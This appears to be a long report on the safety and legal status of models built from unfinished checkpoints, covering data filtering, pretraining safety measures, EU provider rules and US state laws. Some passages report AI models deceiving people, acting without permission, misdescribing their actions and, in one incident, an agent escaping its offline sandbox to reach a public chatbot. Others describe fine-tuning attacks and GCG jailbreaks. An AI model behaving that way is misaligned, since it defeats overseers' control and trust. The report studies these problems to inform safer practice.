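The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage, which uses selected data. A milder version uses the classifier in the final stage only, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

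The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. It tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The standard test is a poor measure because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the team trained its unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the researchers do not show the model the options together, but compare the probability it gives to each. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

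This ignorance matters for a derived model only if it lasts. To test that, the team fine-tuned its models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those with post-training safeguards. That still isn't a high barrier in absolute terms, because the attack took only 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than compute, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

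Most people who build on a checkpoint aren't trying to break its safeguards, so the test with harmless data is more relevant to them. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles didn't change their scores on dangerous biology, because they had never learned the material that later training might uncover. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text.

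The filter doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and put a scientific abstract containing the answer into each prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt. Adding web search to an agent built from a filtered checkpoint therefore restores its access to some of the information the filter removed.

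O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting the dangerous documents with wrong facts and mixing them into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. They suspect the false texts still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Because the filter was active from the first token, a checkpoint from any point in such a run should lack the knowledge too. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer starts filtering halfway. Every checkpoint from that run, whether saved before or after filtering began, would have trained on dangerous documents. The later ones might have forgotten some of that material, much as models forget other facts that stop appearing in their data.

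Continued pretraining could also undo the filter by accident. If the flagged documents are of average length, 100 billion tokens of similar but unfiltered web text would contain about eight billion tokens of them, more than 25 times the amount used in the attack. Much of this would be harmless biology, since the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the final stage, and the attack text was more concentrated. Still, a company that continues training a filtered checkpoint on ordinary web data shouldn't assume that the filter's effect carries over in full to the derived model. O'Brien and colleagues also did no instruction tuning on their models, so we can't learn from the experiment how well the filter works in a finished assistant.

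### Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Filtering training data works less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained in 2025 on data without harmful or toxic text. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can remove a technical fact because it comes from a small set of documents, but a tendency to be rude or to comply with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge. They also speculate that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it.

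An alternative is to keep the harmful material but rewrite it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, took three such measures from Maini and colleagues:

- A language model rewrites harmful pages so that they keep useful facts and explain what is dangerous about the subject.
- It turns the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other side declines.
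- A special tag, inserted at random positions in harmful text, teaches the model to associate such text with the tag.

The tag allows a safer way of producing answers, called SafeBeam. The model writes ten partial answers in parallel, and the program drops the half most likely to continue with the tag. This only works if the model has learned what the tag stands for, so a branch taken before the tags entered the data can't use SafeBeam until its maker trains it on tagged text.

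Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until the measures began, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, and after one pass of fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. They also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it.

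| Test | Safest start with ordinary answers | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary answers, the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe. This is consistent with the idea that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to handle it well.

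The experiment is also relevant to branching, although Sam and colleagues didn't design it for that. The model with the 20% start is in effect a branch from a checkpoint trained on 120 billion tokens without safety measures, followed by 480 billion tokens with them. With ordinary answers, without SafeBeam, it was at least as safe as the model that had the measures throughout. This suggests that a maker can start from a parent that had no safety measures and add them later, given the data and a long enough run. A maker who plans to use SafeBeam has more reason to look for a parent that had the measures from the start, because with SafeBeam that model was the safest in three of the four tests.

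The result was obtained under two conditions that many derived models won't meet. The early checkpoint had trained on unusually clean text, whereas a typical unfinished checkpoint has trained on the web as it is. Even the late start left 240 billion tokens for the measures, far more than any fine-tuning run. There are also signs that the measures' effects are less durable when they start later. The test closest to what a customer does with a model is the mathematics fine-tuning. After it, ordinary answers were safer when the measures had started at 0% or 20% than at 60%, although Sam and colleagues' summary groups the 20% and 60% starts together.

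Every model went through the same instruction tuning, yet some came out safer than others. So the choice of parent still affects safety when the derived model's maker adds a full course of safety training. A company comparing two candidate parents should test their safety both before and after that training.

The effect of timing itself is harder to isolate, because a model that starts the measures earlier also trains on more of the safety data. Sam and colleagues report that more of this data did not always make a model safer, which suggests that timing has its own effect. However, the error bands in their charts come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much results would vary between pretraining runs with the same setup. A preference for starting at 20% rather than 60% in models this small is weak evidence for planning a run of trillions of tokens.

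Starting the safety measures early did not visibly reduce ability. The model with measures from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 35.6% for the model that started them 60% of the way through training and 36.1% for the model without them. The gap was wider on factual recall (TriviaQA), where the three models scored 12.7%, 5.8% and 6.0% respectively. Sam and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the rewritten text. Models with an early start were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests normally.

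In a run like this one, where the measures begin at 120 billion tokens, a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens has not been trained to refuse requests or use the tag, and it has little familiarity with harmful material. A checkpoint at 300 billion has had 180 billion tokens with the measures, or three eighths of what the finished model gets. Nobody has measured how much of the finished model's safety this later checkpoint has, because the study tested complete runs and not intermediate checkpoints.

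### Claude Opus 4 before and after its repair

Developers change a model's behaviour most deliberately in post-training, so a copy from the middle of that stage can differ sharply from the released model. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes an early snapshot that Apollo Research, an outside group, tested for deception. In scenarios where deception would help the model reach its goal, the snapshot acted deceptively so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

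Anthropic found that early versions also followed harmful instructions far too readily in the system prompt, the standing instructions written by whoever deploys the model. It attributed this partly to a fine-tuning dataset it had accidentally left out, and reported that it had largely fixed the problem before release.

Apollo's verdict therefore applies to the snapshot, and Anthropic's later safety results apply to the released model. Anyone who had branched from the snapshot would have started with the flawed behaviour, and the released model's good results would have misled them. They could have repaired their branch with the missing dataset if they had known about it and had access to it.

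The case is less informative about whether such a fault is hard to remove. If Anthropic kept training the same weights, then further post-training can correct the behaviour, at least as far as tests can detect. If Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the stage with the missing data, the released model never had the fault in its weights, so the case provides no evidence about removal.

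### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, a tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult.

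Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than the previous version. OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the model before launch and gave no new date.

That earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a related test only weeks before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives models a difficult or impossible task and checks whether they go beyond the target they are authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. The next version may have inherited some of these improvements, but it still didn't meet the company's standard.

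A single test can also make a model look safer than it is. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the victim relies on. Both tests check whether a model exceeds its permissions, but they rank the two models in opposite order.

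Moon's Engadget article *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cites The New York Times for the decision to scrap the release. Engadget reportedly also said that OpenAI would use the model's base for further training, which would make it a parent checkpoint. Jain's remarks in Mint don't mention such a plan, so the claim warrants some caution.

Whether the faults carry over would depend largely on what "base" means. If it means the pretrained model, faults that arose in post-training would not pass on through the weights. These faults may well have arisen there. Mint describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits, and reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks could push a model towards persistence. But this is an inference, and pretraining may have contributed. If "base" means the weights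 after some or all of post-training, a new model would start with the faulty behaviour and OpenAI would have to train it away.

OpenAI has since published further models, and it is tempting to read them as descendants. GPT-6.1 Sol came out just after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives its safety figures:

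| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Digital Trends doesn't make clear which model the last column refers to, but it is almost certainly GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI uses for comparison on its own page, rather than the shelved model. The figures show that GPT-6.1 Sol behaved better than its predecessor, while GPT-6.1 Astra, which has the same version number, behaved worse than its own predecessor in some respects.

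OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers a new Astra and a new Sol and includes a section on deception. It appeared seven weeks after the cancellation, which is consistent with either a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or a model with a different parent. Names and dates can't establish which weights a model came from, so these releases are no evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra's faults passed to a later model or that OpenAI removed them from one.

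A separate incident shortly before the cancellation involved a model that OpenAI said was not GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training, and that was supposed to work offline, exploited a weakness in the network's address system and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Checkpoints saved shortly before the incident may already contain the tendency that led to it, so going back to the latest one would not necessarily remove that tendency.

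### Which test results still apply to an earlier branch

A safety test evaluates one set of weights under one set of conditions. Its result applies to a model branched from an earlier checkpoint only if whatever produced the result was already present at that checkpoint. The table sorts the main kinds of favourable result by this rule.

| Result for the finished model | What it says about an earlier checkpoint | What to test in the derived model |
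|---|---|---|
| It lacks dangerous knowledge because the developer filtered the data from the start | The checkpoint very probably lacks it too | Knowledge after any training on unfiltered text; use of documents in the prompt |
| It appears to lack dangerous knowledge because of post-training | Nothing; a checkpoint from before that stage may well have the knowledge | Knowledge, including after fine-tuning |
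| It can't do a dangerous task, even after training aimed at that task | The checkpoint probably can't either | The task itself, if the new training covers a related field |
| It refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks | Nothing, if the branch came before the refusals did | Refusals and jailbreaks |
| It stays within its permissions and reports its actions accurately | Very little, even within post-training | Long tasks with the tools and permissions of the actual product |

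The third row is the most likely to give false comfort. An unfinished checkpoint is usually less capable than the finished model, so a limit on what the finished model can do is a reasonable guide to the checkpoint, but a poor guide to what someone later builds on it. DeepSeek's coding model branched off about halfway through its parent's training run and ended up better at reasoning than the finished model. A branch trained heavily on code could likewise become better than the finished model at finding security flaws.

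Unfavourable results need the same care, because a finished model that deceives its users may have developed the fault long before the branch point or long after it. As with a backdoor, testing the saved checkpoints can narrow down when the fault appeared, but this works best for checkpoints that can already follow instructions. A pretrained model asked to report on its own work may just continue the text, which is neither honest nor deceptive, so a low deception score at that stage is not evidence that the fault was absent.

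It also takes many attempts to show that a rare fault is absent. Suppose a model breaks its limits with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing no violation in n attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n. A maker who sees no violations in 100 attempts can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. At a rate just below that, an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day would still commit dozens of violations daily. The calculation also covers only the kind of task in the test, which is how GPT-6 Astra could score zero on one test and do badly on another. Backdoors are even harder to detect, because no number of attempts will reveal them without the trigger.

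Safety tests are best run on the final weights, after the last round of fine-tuning or merging, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. Running the same tests on the parent shows whether a problem came from the checkpoint or from the maker's own training, and so whether a different parent would help. OpenAI retests its own variants. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, supplements another model's card but has its own sections on jailbreaks, respecting warnings and deceiving users.

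## Who is responsible for a model built on someone else's unfinished run?

Cursor launched its programming model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. A developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn passed Cursor's network traffic through a program that made each request readable, and one request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The name includes the parent model, "rl" for reinforcement learning, and what look like a date and a step number. Fynn needed only this name, which Cursor had left visible, whereas statistical tests of parentage need the model's weights or many of its answers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot AI's employees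 with the discovery instead.

Cursor soon confirmed the connection. Co-founder Aman Sanger wrote that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base of the next model. The Indian Express (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base. The Decoder reports a quarter of the pretraining instead, which is a different claim because Cursor also used compute for reinforcement learning.

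The company kept its promise in May with Composer 2.5. On the product page, Cursor names Kimi K2.5 as the checkpoint behind both models and says its own training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. Both shares are Cursor's own figures, and it did not give the totals needed to check them.

Kimi K2.5 was a finished model that Moonshot AI had already released, so the case shows a failure to disclose a parent model, not the use of an unfinished checkpoint. Moonshot AI did, however, start K2.5 itself from a near-final checkpoint of Kimi K2. Disclosure is harder when the parent is unfinished, because a name like "Olmo 3" doesn't identify which checkpoint was used.

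### What a licence passes on

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2 lets anyone use and change the model, but those who pass on copies must include the copyright notice and the licence text. Moonshot AI gives no warranty and accepts no liability, so a company whose model inherits a fault from Kimi K2 can't expect compensation from Moonshot AI under this licence.

Moonshot AI added one condition to the standard MIT licence. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name, even if it uses only a derivative of the model. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the K2.5 version, which requires the name "Kimi K2.5".

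Cursor's revenue reportedly exceeded $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, eight times the limit. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. However, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot AI said that Cursor used the model under an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. A separate contract can replace the terms of a public licence, but Moonshot AI didn't say whether this one waived the attribution requirement, so the public evidence doesn't establish a breach.

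The condition on derivatives applies however many times someone retrains the model, but it passes on very little information about training, because a copyright notice doesn't include the branch point, the data or the known faults. If a company offers the model only over the internet, its customers receive no copy and may never see the notice.

Licence terms can also change from one release to the next. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The requirement also covers derivative models. A builder should therefore keep the licence that came with the exact checkpoint it downloaded.

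### What a model card should record about a parent

Even prominent models have gaps in their recorded ancestry. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base model of *Kimi K2.5* as "undefined" and notes that no base weights were found, although Moonshot AI's paper names the parent model.

European law requires developers to give some documentation to companies that build a general-purpose model into their products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the model's intended tasks, architecture and technical requirements, and the type, origin and selection of its data. It doesn't list the learning rate or the state of the run at a particular checkpoint, which someone continuing the run needs most.

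A useful card for an unfinished checkpoint would include more information. The entries below describe an imaginary checkpoint taken 4 trillion tokens into a 12-trillion-token run.

| Record | Example entry | Why a builder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and file | Second attempt, restarted at 3 trillion tokens; a digital fingerprint of the weights file | Two attempts can produce different checkpoints at the same token count |
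| Position | Step 1,000,000; 4 trillion of 12 trillion planned tokens; before decay | It shows which later training the checkpoint missed |
| Data seen | 75% web text, 20% code, 5% mathematics; newest page from March 2026; some instruction-style text | It helps with replay, the knowledge cutoff and leaked test questions |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, constant since step 2,000; AdamW; optimiser state included | The builder can continue without a new warmup |
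| Tests | General knowledge and memorised email addresses, on this checkpoint; refusals not tested | Nobody mistakes the finished model's results for this checkpoint's |
| Known faults | Wrong medicine doses on some web pages, found at 6 trillion tokens; entry added later | The builder can test for the fault or choose another parent |

The last entry is the only one the developer has to keep updating after publication. Repairs to the original don't reach models already derived from it, so an updated card may be the only warning the makers of those models get.

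The builder's own card should copy these entries or link to a permanent version of them, then add the same details for the new training. It also has to identify the weights the builder tested. Cursor describes a system that trains Composer on real user interactions and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. At that pace, a test result labelled only "Composer" could refer to weights that Cursor has since replaced.

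### When a modified model gets a new provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company or person that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the most detailed official interpretation of the Act on this subject. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

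The guidelines measure training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which adds duties to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

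The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pretraining run and to include anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick concludes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the original provider's later development never creates a new model. On this reading, DeepSeek's coding model would be part of DeepSeek-V2's lifecycle, even though DeepSeek trained it on more tokens after the branch point than before.

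When another company does the training, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

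Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute. To pass that threshold, someone who builds on Arcee's TrueBase at its existing size would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion additional tokens, even if only the ten trillion before the branch count as the original training. If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then probably count as the provider of Composer 2 for customers in the EU.

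A derived model can also cross the systemic-risk threshold when its parent didn't. The Commission's estimate for large language models is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is the compute, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their weights at once, but Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion at a time. It trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so using 32 billion for P gives a rough estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total was about 2.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Kimi K2.5's compute counts towards Composer 2's total because the Commission includes the training behind any existing weights that a model starts from. The result depends heavily on what Robinson included in his "quarter", so it isn't evidence that Cursor broke a rule, but it does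 give Cursor a reason to do the calculation properly.

A developer can become a provider by supplying a checkpoint to just one customer. It places a general-purpose model on the EU market when it first supplies the model commercially to a company there. If the developer supplies the model outside the EU and the customer builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer normally still counts as the provider. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead.

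### Half the compute, or a sixth?

The one-third test is ambiguous for unfinished checkpoints. Suppose a developer trains a model on 12 trillion tokens and publishes the checkpoint at 4 trillion. Another firm trains that checkpoint on 2 trillion more without changing its size. The number of weights cancels out, so the firm's share is:

share = (6 · P · 2 trillion) / (6 · P · D) = 2 trillion / D

If D is the training up to the branch point, the share is 2/4, or 50%, and the firm is probably a provider. If D is the full run, it is 2/12, or 17%, and the firm is probably not. For a model with seven billion weights, the firm's training takes 8.4 × 10²² operations, and the possible thresholds are:

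| Original compute | Operations | One third | Is the firm above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the branch point | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10²² | Yes |
| The full run | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | No |
| Unknown and impossible to estimate | – | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |

The guidelines don't settle which figure counts. The test refers to "the original model", and the section on downstream modifiers has no example of a checkpoint from the middle of a run. But the Commission writes that different stages of development are not different models. This favours the figure for the full run, because the checkpoint would then be only a stage of the 12-trillion-token model.

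The purpose of the test supports counting the original model's compute only up to the branch point. The Commission chose a third because it expects that much training to change a model significantly. The firm changed a model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the developer's later 8 trillion had no effect on the firm's copy. For models without systemic risk, the Commission also defines training compute as the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, and the later training updated only the developer's copy.

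Using the full run also means that the firm's status can change while the developer is still training. The firm's share is 40% when the developer has reached 5 trillion tokens, but it falls below a third once the developer passes 6 trillion. The firm would then stop being a provider even though it had done nothing further. Counting only the training up to the branch point gives a fixed answer and seems the better reading, but a regulator could reasonably disagree.

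The two readings give different answers when the firm adds between 1.3 and 4 trillion tokens. A firm in this range would be wise to prepare the documentation. Staying below a third doesn't fully protect it, because the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly. The Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as decisive, but the guidelines call it indicative. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment.

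The ambiguity could matter more for a larger model. If the model had 200 billion weights, the full run would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. The firm's model would have been trained on only 6 trillion tokens in total, which would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. The firm is the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model if the branch point determines everything, but it isn't a provider at all if the full run does.

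A regulator could also combine the two readings, treating the firm as a provider because of its 50% share and the parent as a systemic-risk model because of the full run. The guidelines presume that a new provider's model poses systemic risk if the original model is classified that way. The firm would then have the heaviest duties, even though its own model never reached the compute threshold.

### Models that resemble a safe one

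The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives providers of systemic-risk models a way to show that they meet their duties. It calls for signatories to run lighter tests throughout the model's lifecycle, for example whenever training reaches a certain amount of compute, so a signatory may have test results from close to a branch point. The code's preamble encourages cooperation with companies that modify the model, which may include agreements to share information, but it does not oblige signatories to hand over the results.

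The code also requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. If the developer shows that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller ones, it has little more to do for them. A developer can also skip independent outside testing for a similarly safe or safer model, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. It may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

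This relief doesn't automatically extend to a branch of a safe model. An early checkpoint may well score no higher than the finished model on the dangerous-skill benchmarks used to compare them. But a checkpoint saved before post-training lacks the finished model's refusals, so its new maker would have to add comparable safeguards. An outside company may also know too little about the original's safeguards to make the comparison. The provision is therefore most useful to a developer branching off its own run.

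### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses an absolute compute threshold instead of a share. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't specify a compute fraction for "substantially modified".

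A company that builds on another's checkpoint will rarely have duties under SB 53, because the definition of a developer appears to require that the company itself use more than 10²⁶ operations. To reach that with only 2 trillion tokens, the firm in the example would need a model with more than 8 trillion weights, so the choice between 50% and 17% doesn't arise. However, a firm could change another company's model considerably without having to report anything.

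The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The EU guidelines are more lenient on distillation, since a developer need not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, so the final text may differ from the June version.

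### Who should have the duties?

The original developer has the data, the training records and the earlier checkpoints, so it knows things about the checkpoint that no one else can easily find out. It can also investigate a fault once for everyone who built on the model. A builder can test for problems it has thought of, but its tests may miss a hidden trigger or a private document in the training data. Large developers also tend to have more money and staff for this work than the companies that adapt their models.

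The builder, on the other hand, chooses the new data, the tools the model can use and the customers who get access, usually without consulting the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly on these grounds, arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. Holding the original developers responsible for every derived model could also discourage them from releasing intermediate checkpoints, many of which come from non-profits and universities that earn nothing from them.

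Compute is a poor basis for setting a builder's obligations. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards, and this takes far less than the threshold of a third of the model's pretraining compute. A much longer run on harmless legal text might cross the threshold and add little danger. Tests for changed behaviour would measure the risk more directly, but a company can calculate its compute before training and only learns the test results afterwards.

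A sensible division of duties would follow what each side knows and controls. The original developer would document each checkpoint it publishes or supplies, and announce any faults it finds later. The builder would test the final model and take responsibility for how it sells and deploys that model. The developer could ask people who download a checkpoint for a contact address so that it can send them warnings, though these would not reach builders who got their copies from other builders.

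The EU's rules already split the documentation roughly this way, but they leave a gap for unfinished checkpoints. A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification, which in the example is the last 2 trillion tokens. The original developer documents the model from the 12-trillion-token run. Neither has a clear duty to describe the model as it stood at 4 trillion tokens, the version the firm built on.

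Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on their models, although they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers who restrict a checkpoint to research don't qualify for this exemption, because the Commission requires the licence to allow general use. The law can therefore require less documentation for a checkpoint that anyone may turn into a product than for one licensed only for research.
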